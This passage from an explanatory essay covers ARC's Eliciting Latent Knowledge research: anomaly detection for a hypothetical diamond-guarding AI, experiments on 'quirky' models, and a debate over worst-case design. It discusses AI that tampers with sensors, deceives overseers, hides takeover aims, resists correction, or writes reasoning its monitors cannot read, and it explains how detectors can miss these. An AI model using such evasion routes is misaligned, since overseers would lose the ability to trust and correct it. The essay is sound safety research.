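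| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted forecasts | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.05% | ε = 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight reflects off it | 60% | pass | pass | pass |
| Lamplight reflects off it | 39.9% | pass | pass | pass |
| Emergency lighting reflects off it | 0.06% | reject | pass | pass |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.04% | reject | reject | pass |

With ε at 0.1 percent, daylight and lamplight together cover enough of the forecasts to count as a possible complete set, so the detector rejects anything else. At 0.03 percent, every possible set must include tampering, so the detector misses it. The rule works only if ε is at least the total share of bad reasons but smaller than the share of the rarest good one. In Christiano's example, there are a billion equally common kinds of object permanence and ε is one in a billion, so the detector can't tell any single kind from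 tampering. He considers the resulting false alarms manageable.

The sets must also consist of whole mechanisms. If a set could include or exclude individual cases, some set would always leave out only the new case, and the detector would reject every plan.

### Clever defences look abnormal too

A more serious kind of false alarm occurs when the AI does something new and useful. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted scenes, but later a thief arrives and the AI stops him with an ingenious defence. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the detector may flag the defence as it would flag tampering, even though the owner bought the system for defences like this one. Restricting the AI to plans that keep the diamond on camera by familiar means would still allow some plans that no person could follow, but it would rule out others that the owner needs.

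Christiano's suggested remedy uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When the AI stops a thief, the camera and the plate agree for the same reason as on a quiet night, because both respond to the diamond. A thief who tampers has to falsify each reading separately. The detector therefore looks for explanations that account for both the sensors' agreement in the trusted scenes and each separate reading in the new scene. It then checks whether every such explanation also accounts for the agreement in the new scene. After an ingenious defence, every one does, because the defence affects both readings through the diamond. After tampering, an explanation can include the thief's separate effects on the camera and the plate without accounting for their agreement.

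This remedy seems less promising against a fake with the right look and weight. Like the diamond, the fake affects both sensors through a single object, so their nearest common cause may only be that something with this look and weight is on the plate. The original test would reject both the fake and the ingenious defence, but the two-sensor test might accept them. Sensors that respond to other properties of diamond would help, but ARC had hoped to avoid relying on extra sensors. Christiano had mostly set the remedy aside until he had a workable definition of explanation.

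### What the predictor must still contain

Anomaly detection has an advantage over translation when the predictor has stopped tracking the diamond. In the "child AI" case from *Is ELK enough?*, an honest translator helps only if the owner knows what to ask. An anomaly detector can flag the scene without being asked a question, because the prediction of normal footage depends on what the child AI can do, which was not true in any trusted scene.

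But detection still requires the predictor's computation to differ in some way between the normal and abnormal cases. The thrifty predictor ends up in the same state for a safe diamond and a perfect fake. If it gets there by simulating the theft, the detector can find the theft in its intermediate steps, but if it has learned a shortcut that sends both plans straight to that state, the detector has nothing to find. The existence problem is therefore smaller than it was for translation, but it remains.

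The complexity argument is also weaker here. An explanation of a huge predictor may be huge, but it would be manageable if it grew in proportion to the predictor, and developers would not be choosing between it and a short human simulator that fits the same labels. Christiano writes that if finding explanations were the only obstacle, ELK would be a purely algorithmic problem. He also suspects that where ARC's search methods fail, no approach would work, because gradient descent couldn't learn an honest reporter even with correct labels.

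A short but useless explanation could still compete with the right one: the footage shows a diamond because the SmartVault's search picks plans whose footage shows a diamond. This explanation is true of every trusted scene and stays short however large the predictor gets, but it covers tampering just as well. Christiano excludes the plainest version by requiring an explanation in terms of the weights and the inputs, without reference to why anyone trained the model. But a predictor may forecast what people and other AIs will do from their goals, so the explanation can still refer to purposes. "A capable agent is working to keep a diamond on camera" could then be part of the predictor's actual mechanism, and it would apply to both an honest guard and a forger. Preventing this requires a rule about how much detail an explanation must give, and a preference for short explanations would work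 against such a rule.

### Whether two causes can always be told apart

Even if the predictor reaches its forecast in two different ways, there may be no efficient way to tell which one it used. A method for recognizing prime numbers shows how this could happen. By a theorem of Fermat's, if N is prime, then a^N and a leave the same remainder when divided by N, for every whole number a. Lecture notes from MIT use this to show that 91 is not prime, since dividing 2⁹¹ by 91 leaves 37, not 2. The number 341 = 11 × 31 is also not prime, but it passes this test with a = 2 and fails only when another value, such as a = 3, is tried.

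Some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass the test for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and each of them minus 1 (2, 10 and 16) divides 561 − 1 = 560. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors, so the test gives the same result for two different reasons.

Suppose an AI knows about primes only through this test and searches for a number that passes and has some further property. If that property is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number, although nothing in the AI represents the difference between that number and a prime. A predictor that understood "the diamond is safe" in a similar way could approve a plan that tampers with the cameras by the same reasoning it applies to every good plan.

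The intermediate steps do contain a clue. Calculating 2⁵⁶⁰ by repeated squaring passes through 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, which leave remainders of 67 and 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, any number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 would itself leave 1 or 560, so the 67 shows that 561 is composite. Faster and more reliable tests use this fact. But mathematicians knew Fermat's theorem for over 300 years before they had such tests, and an automatic detector would have to find the clue without being told any number theory.

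This example shows that knowing a mechanism doesn't automatically give us a way to recognize its exceptions. It is not an example of causes that can't be told apart efficiently, since good primality tests exist. A theft seems easier to recognize than a composite number, because a predictor modeling a theft has to represent a long series of events that don't happen on a quiet night. If no efficient test could separate a safe diamond from a fake, translation would fail too, because an honest answer to "Is the diamond real?" would be such a test.

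Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs for each input. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that if a network's weights hid its workings this well, analysing them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

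### Experiments on models with two ways of answering

Researchers can test anomaly detectors before anyone has a theory of explanation. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, did this with "quirky" models, which answer accurately when a prompt starts with "Alice:" and follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it starts with "Bob:". The detector has to flag Bob-style answers without being given labelled examples of them.

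*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on such models. A typical scoring rule measures how far a new activation lies from the average of the trusted ones, relative to their usual spread. Some detectors separated the two modes very well on some tasks, but none did so for every model and task. According to the study, the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones.

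These detectors pick up unusual activations, a much cruder signal than the failure of an explanation. They may react to Bob's name rather than to how the model reached its answer, so experiments need controls such as unfamiliar names for which the model answers correctly. An ingenious defence of the vault would probably produce unusual activations too.

Christiano had proposed harder tests, in which a model can produce the same behaviour for either of two reasons that arise naturally. For instance, a language model may write a character who gets a fact wrong because the model itself lacks the fact, or because it represents the character as not knowing it. He also proposed small versions of the vault, in which a robot pushes coloured rocks around a grid monitored by two cameras and a pressure plate. He expected ordinary training on labels to solve these, because nothing in them makes the human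 simulator easier to learn. They would test whether a detector could work without the labels.

### From detecting anomalies to explaining networks

By 2026, ARC was working mainly on explanations themselves. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whatever people can estimate by running a system on random samples, they can estimate at least as well by analysing the system's structure. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that uses the weights to estimate a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does.

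Trained networks are much harder because training builds structure into the weights. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a computation does has a good explanation, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. In the discussion below the post, he adds that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining its AlgZoo collection, which includes a network with 432 parameters, would be a huge milestone. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if the approach fails, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

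Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of ARC's plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives only its author's own views, reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The author can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly put it on hold while it tries to explain why models perform well at all.

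Explanations also have to take some facts about the world as given. Analyzing a network's weights can't reveal how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC would learn such facts from data. It considers this safe because nothing has optimized the world to deceive the network's developers, whereas training may have optimized the network to deceive them. Explanations therefore need to keep facts about the world separate from claims about the network. If an explanation took "this system protects the diamond" as a fact learned from data, it would account for every trusted scene and detect no tampering.

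ARC's current plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train it to lower that estimate. When a reader of *Returning to ARC* asked how this could expose a model with hidden aims, Christiano answered that developers could ask for the probability that something would look badly wrong if they investigated. That probability should jump when the model attempts a takeover, unless the attempt would also fool the investigators, since an estimate of what they would see can't distinguish the diamond from a perfect fake. To cover that case, he wrote, ARC would have to refer to the causes of observations as well as the observations themselves, as the 2022 proposal tried to do. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

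## Whether to design for the worst case

ARC rejects a training method if anyone can describe one coherent case in which it yields a dishonest reporter, even if nobody will ever build the predictor in that case. People who debate this standard often conflate three claims: that a predictor could have an alien ontology, that future predictors probably will, and that methods should work on such a predictor even if it is unlikely. ARC wants methods that work even in unlikely cases, so showing that alien predictors are unlikely doesn't refute its position. Anyone who argues that people should spend years preparing for alien predictors still has to show more than that they are possible.

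### What counts as a plausible failure

Christiano described the approach before the ELK report, in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He thinks people should be able to avoid this outcome whatever neural networks turn out to learn. In the comments, he compares the outcome to a computer recording every keystroke after someone unzips a malicious file. Good software should prevent that whatever the facts about compression are.

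The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough for him to go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves otherwise, which he called "a pretty low bar".

Some worst-case stories turn out to be impossible. In one, an AI forecasts video by simulating atoms, including those of the computer that stores the video. It reads the forecast directly off the simulated computer and never learns how atoms relate to anything people care about. Christiano noticed that this is impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself. He then changed the story so that the AI reasons about parts of the world with high-level shortcuts. Its model is still lower-level than the human one, or just alien and simpler, and the original difficulty came back.

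Surviving this kind of scrutiny shows that an alien predictor is possible, but not that it is likely. One commenter on the post made a similar point about misaligned AI, arguing that most possible bridges would fall down but newly finished bridges almost always stay up. Another replied that this depends on someone being able to design a bridge that stays up, which nobody can yet do for AI. Both points apply to ontologies. Knowing what share of possible predictors use alien variables tells us little about which predictors training on real data will produce, but nobody knows how to ensure that training produces one with familiar variables.

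### What kind of mismatch ARC expects

ARC thinks clean mismatches, such as people modelling solid objects while the AI models atoms, are unlikely. It worries more about messy mismatches, which are hard to describe because people may have no words for the AI's variables. Christiano and colleagues make a few guesses in a footnote. An AI's rules of thumb about how to think might be inseparable from its beliefs about particular things. It might represent familiar structures in some dual way, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. The SmartVault's predictor might have no variable for a theft, only thousands of small correlations between door timings, shadows and camera noise that together change the forecast as a theft would.

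They don't claim that this is likely. They worry more broadly that optimistic stories about AI thinking in familiar terms may reflect a lack of imagination, but they also find those stories plausible and say that nobody knows enough to be confident. Even large language models, their example of messiness, might use mostly human concepts that researchers haven't yet identified. But they also think models might become less comprehensible as AI surpasses people.

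In the report, Christiano and colleagues were very uncertain whether "ontology identification" makes up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK. These figures are shares of the difficulty, not odds that a predictor will have an alien ontology. Ontology identification is the special case in which the predictor does inference in one unfamiliar model and the challenge is to match it to the human one. The other main difficulty they name is learned optimization. A predictor might run its own learning processes while making a forecast, and a reporter would then have to extract what those processes had learned as well. If the true share is 5 percent, even a perfect way of matching two models would leave nearly all of that difficulty unsolved.

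### Why ARC sets the odds aside

The first reason is Christiano and colleagues' fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone can develop a replacement. This risk is most obvious for methods that assume an AI can't outsmart people. Clear warnings may also come late, because an honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers while viewers can still follow the SmartVault's plans. A good record up to that point is therefore little evidence of how a reporter will answer later. Fast progress in AI would leave even less time to react.

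Working with simple hypothetical cases also lets ARC examine many training methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and study failures that current models may be too weak to show.

An obvious objection is that no real network will do anything as tidy as inference in a Bayes net. Christiano replies that he has not seen an alignment method that works *because* a model is complicated. A bigger, messier network is more likely to have some parts that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part, and the owner of the vault needs to understand the part that tracks the diamond. ARC's researchers similarly defend modeling human thought as inference in a Bayes net. They don't believe that people reason this way, but they would not want alignment to fail in a world where people did.

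Designing for the worst case also covers the predictor that somebody actually builds, because the method has to work however the predictor represents the world. In practice, this guarantee is limited to the cases researchers can imagine, since ARC's goal is a method for which its researchers can't think of a counterexample after trying hard. Christiano expects at best convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure, rather than a proof of safety, and he thinks experiments could still turn up problems that nobody anticipated.

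ARC also requires its methods to be competitive, which rules out an otherwise natural solution, forcing a predictor to keep human concepts. According to a comment in the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the best net for making predictions might be an incomprehensible one, so developers who insisted on human concepts could lose out to others who didn't. The commenter thought this approach might still work in practice if the loss of accuracy is small and developers agree to avoid the more dangerous option. ARC isn't looking for a solution of that form, so its standard can exclude a method that would have been good enough.

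According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about alignment usually seem to rely on one of two hopes. Some expect honest reporting to be easy even for arbitrarily intelligent systems. Others expect it to become hard only for superintelligent ones, and hope that weaker AIs, trained on tasks that people can break down and check, will have made the situation safer by then. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that doesn't depend on either hope, though they don't try to refute them. They argue that searching for one is useful even if the search fails, because experimenters who know how a method could break know what to measure, and developers with a list of alternatives can adapt faster if their first choice stops working.

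### Nobody chooses the predictor to be awkward

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that people have different reasons for considering the worst case and sometimes confuse them. One reason is that an adversary may be looking for a weakness, in which case a single weakness may be fatal however rare it is. But training isn't an adversary, or as the post puts it, "SGD isn't trying to kill you" (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). If a few dangerous networks could get through training, the risk depends on how common they are, since a network that nobody runs can't do harm. Another reason is to avoid relying on assumptions that might be false, as cryptographers do.

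Both reasons apply to the SmartVault, but to different parts of it. Suppose one plan in a million would fool the reporter. An owner who picked a plan at random would almost never get one of these, but a search through a billion plans will find about a thousand, and if their footage looks better than footage from the other plans, the search will choose one of them. So it makes sense to demand a reporter that isn't fooled by even the worst plan the search can find.

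Nothing in the vault searches for a predictor that is hard to translate. If one training run in a million produced such a predictor, an owner who trained only once would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting one.

This doesn't fully answer ARC, because training does search for accurate predictors. If the most accurate ones use alien variables, training will favour them, even if they are a tiny fraction of all possible networks. ARC's concern therefore depends mostly on how much accuracy a predictor would lose by keeping human concepts, which could be measured for particular systems.

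Some standards fall between the average case and the worst. A commenter on the post recommended "quantile-case" analysis, which asks for a guarantee that holds in all but a chosen small fraction of cases. The commenter thought theoretical computer science had heavily underexplored this option, apart from some work on how many examples a learner needs. For the vault, the guarantee might be that 999 in 1,000 training runs produce an honest reporter. But someone would have to estimate how often training produces each kind of predictor, and there is little basis for doing that for systems that don't exist yet.

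### The case for methods that people can test

The best argument against ARC's standard is that a method could fail on a hypothetical predictor with no human concepts and still work on every system that anyone deploys. Language models learn human concepts from human writing, and small decoders can already read some facts from their activations.

A method that rarely fails still loses ARC's game. Suppose one method would produce a dishonest reporter for one real predictor in 1,000 and another would do so for half of them. Both lose, but the owner of a vault would care a great deal about the difference. Researchers could instead rank methods by how much they reduce the chance of a disaster and improve the best ones through experiments. On this view, contrived counterexamples take time away from work that could make real systems safer.

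Many machine-learning researchers also told ARC that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback and is too loosely connected to the real risks. Christiano and colleagues share many of these concerns. They answer that the game provides its own feedback, because they only work with methods and counterexamples they believe they can make precise, and they count it as a failure when they can't.

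In *My research methodology*, Christiano concedes to the critics that there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work will matter. Even if theory produces a very good algorithm, he expects the practical work to take orders of magnitude more investment than the theory. He therefore wants both kinds of research to happen in parallel.

His optimism about AI doesn't mainly depend on theory either. In the comments he estimates that new alignment techniques might remove 25 to 50 percent of the total risk. He disagrees with more pessimistic people mostly because he thinks "winging it" is much more likely to work until early AI systems have completely changed the situation. He says that if someone asked whether a bridge should stay up even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" He holds AI to a higher standard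 because software that looks for ingenious ways to kill its author seems to him like the result of an avoidable mistake. People who don't share that intuition have less reason to expect a worst-case solution.

The critics' argument has weaknesses too. It doesn't apply to a predictor that learns mostly from sensors, and a model that learned its concepts from human text may stop relying on them once it understands more than people do.

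A rough calculation separates the question of which methods pass ARC's test from the question of how much effort the test deserves:

chance that worst-case work makes the difference = P(severe mismatch) × P(testable methods fail on it) × P(worst-case method is ready in time)

Suppose the first probability, that of a severe mismatch, is 20 percent and the second is 50 percent. For the third, take 10 percent, the chance Christiano gave in 2026 that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time. The product is 1 percent. Spending the same effort on testable methods would do as much good if it raised their overall chance of success by one percentage point. If the probability of a severe mismatch is only 2 percent, the product falls to 0.1 percent.

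All of these inputs are guesses, though the last is an informed one. But they show that the likelihood of an alien ontology matters. ARC can ignore it when deciding whether a counterexample is valid, but anyone deciding how to divide researchers or money has to estimate it. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* added that the answer also depends on what everyone else is doing, since scenarios that others neglect may deserve more attention.

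### Stated odds of success

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of egregious failure at 25 to 50 percent. In the ELK report, also from 2021, he gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. The report notes that its authors had different views.

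He based his optimism on what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't, and he thought the worst-case problem resembled those problems more than the messy practical one did. Another was that modern machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good in theory and also scale well, so alignment might too. His main reason for doubt was how imprecise the problem is. Nobody has defined a "plausible story" or settled which facts about the world a method may rely on.

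After about nine months of work on ELK, a member of ARC put the chance of a full worst-case solution at maybe one in three. By then the team had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had found nothing that looked like a fundamental obstacle. ARC's researchers had disagreed from the start, so the lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean anyone had become more pessimistic.

The report had also predicted significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. ARC changed direction that November, when Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. His 10 percent estimate from 2026 covers a broader programme than ELK, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier numbers, but it doesn't suggest that the worst case is easy.

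### Whether models are becoming harder to read

ARC's worry that more capable models may become less comprehensible can be at least partly tested, and the results so far are mixed. Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps became simpler as a language model trained, and Gurnee and colleagues' concept swaps worked more often in two larger Claude models than in a smaller one. But the agreement Koepke and colleagues measured between language and vision models levelled off in newer language models.

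These results measure different things, and none of them tracks how the difficulty of reading one fact changes over several generations of models, so they don't support a confident forecast either way.

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can check whether those steps become harder to follow. Such a change would not by itself show that a model's ontology had become more alien, because a model can express familiar concepts in writing that people can't read. A model under pressure to be brief might write "D gone, cam loop" to mean that the diamond is missing and the camera is replaying old footage. A longer chain of private abbreviations could be unreadable, making the system harder to monitor, even though every abbreviation stood for an ordinary human idea.

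A model can also describe in plain words something that it represents in another form while using it. In Gurnee and colleagues' line-length experiment, the model tracked a length without writing it down, then stated it as a number. That number was a good translation, but fluent text alone can't show that a translation is good. Christiano and colleagues warned that it may become unclear whether a language model is using words to explain its own beliefs or to predict what a person would say.

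Less readable reasoning is still concerning because it removes evidence that people could compare with what they find inside the network. To learn whether the internal concepts themselves are becoming alien, researchers would have to study the activations, for instance by repeating description-length probing for the same facts on successive model generations. A predictor that outputs only camera footage doesn't write any reasoning.

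### What would change minds

Christiano has said that if the failure stories contradicted something known about the world, he might add an assumption that makes alignment possible and discard every story that violates it. The clearest such contradiction would come from a proof that any sufficiently accurate predictor must keep variables from which people can easily recover everyday facts. The existing theorems about shared variables don't prove this, because they depend on conditions that a predictor could violate.

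ARC might also conclude that its goal is unachievable. Christiano and colleagues hoped that their game would lead either to a method that works on paper or to a test case on which every algorithm they can think of fails, and which undermines their belief that ELK should be possible. Christiano would also count such a case as a success, since it might reveal which assumptions any working method must make. Good experimental results on current models would not meet ARC's standard, although they should make the investment look less urgent.

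People who favour testable methods should be more responsive to trends. They would have reason to reconsider if tests with staged tampering showed honest translators becoming longer or less accurate as predictors improved. They would have a stronger reason if a reporter passed every ordinary check on a system nobody had built to be difficult, then repeated the viewers' mistakes about a staged theft. The argument for preparing for the worst case would weaken if reporters kept getting such cases right across several generations of more capable systems and with different kinds of training data.

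The prediction market *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* lists outcomes that would lead its creator to stop counting ELK as a major problem: someone finds a worst-case solution that is fairly easy to implement, alignment research shifts to a substantially simpler subproblem that proves to be the crux, or someone shows conclusively that ELK will be easy in practice, or unnecessary, up to at least superhuman AI. In July 2025, traders gave a 74 percent chance that ELK would still be a major problem. Showing that ELK is easy for superhuman systems would be difficult, because people can stage test thefts only with tricks they understand.
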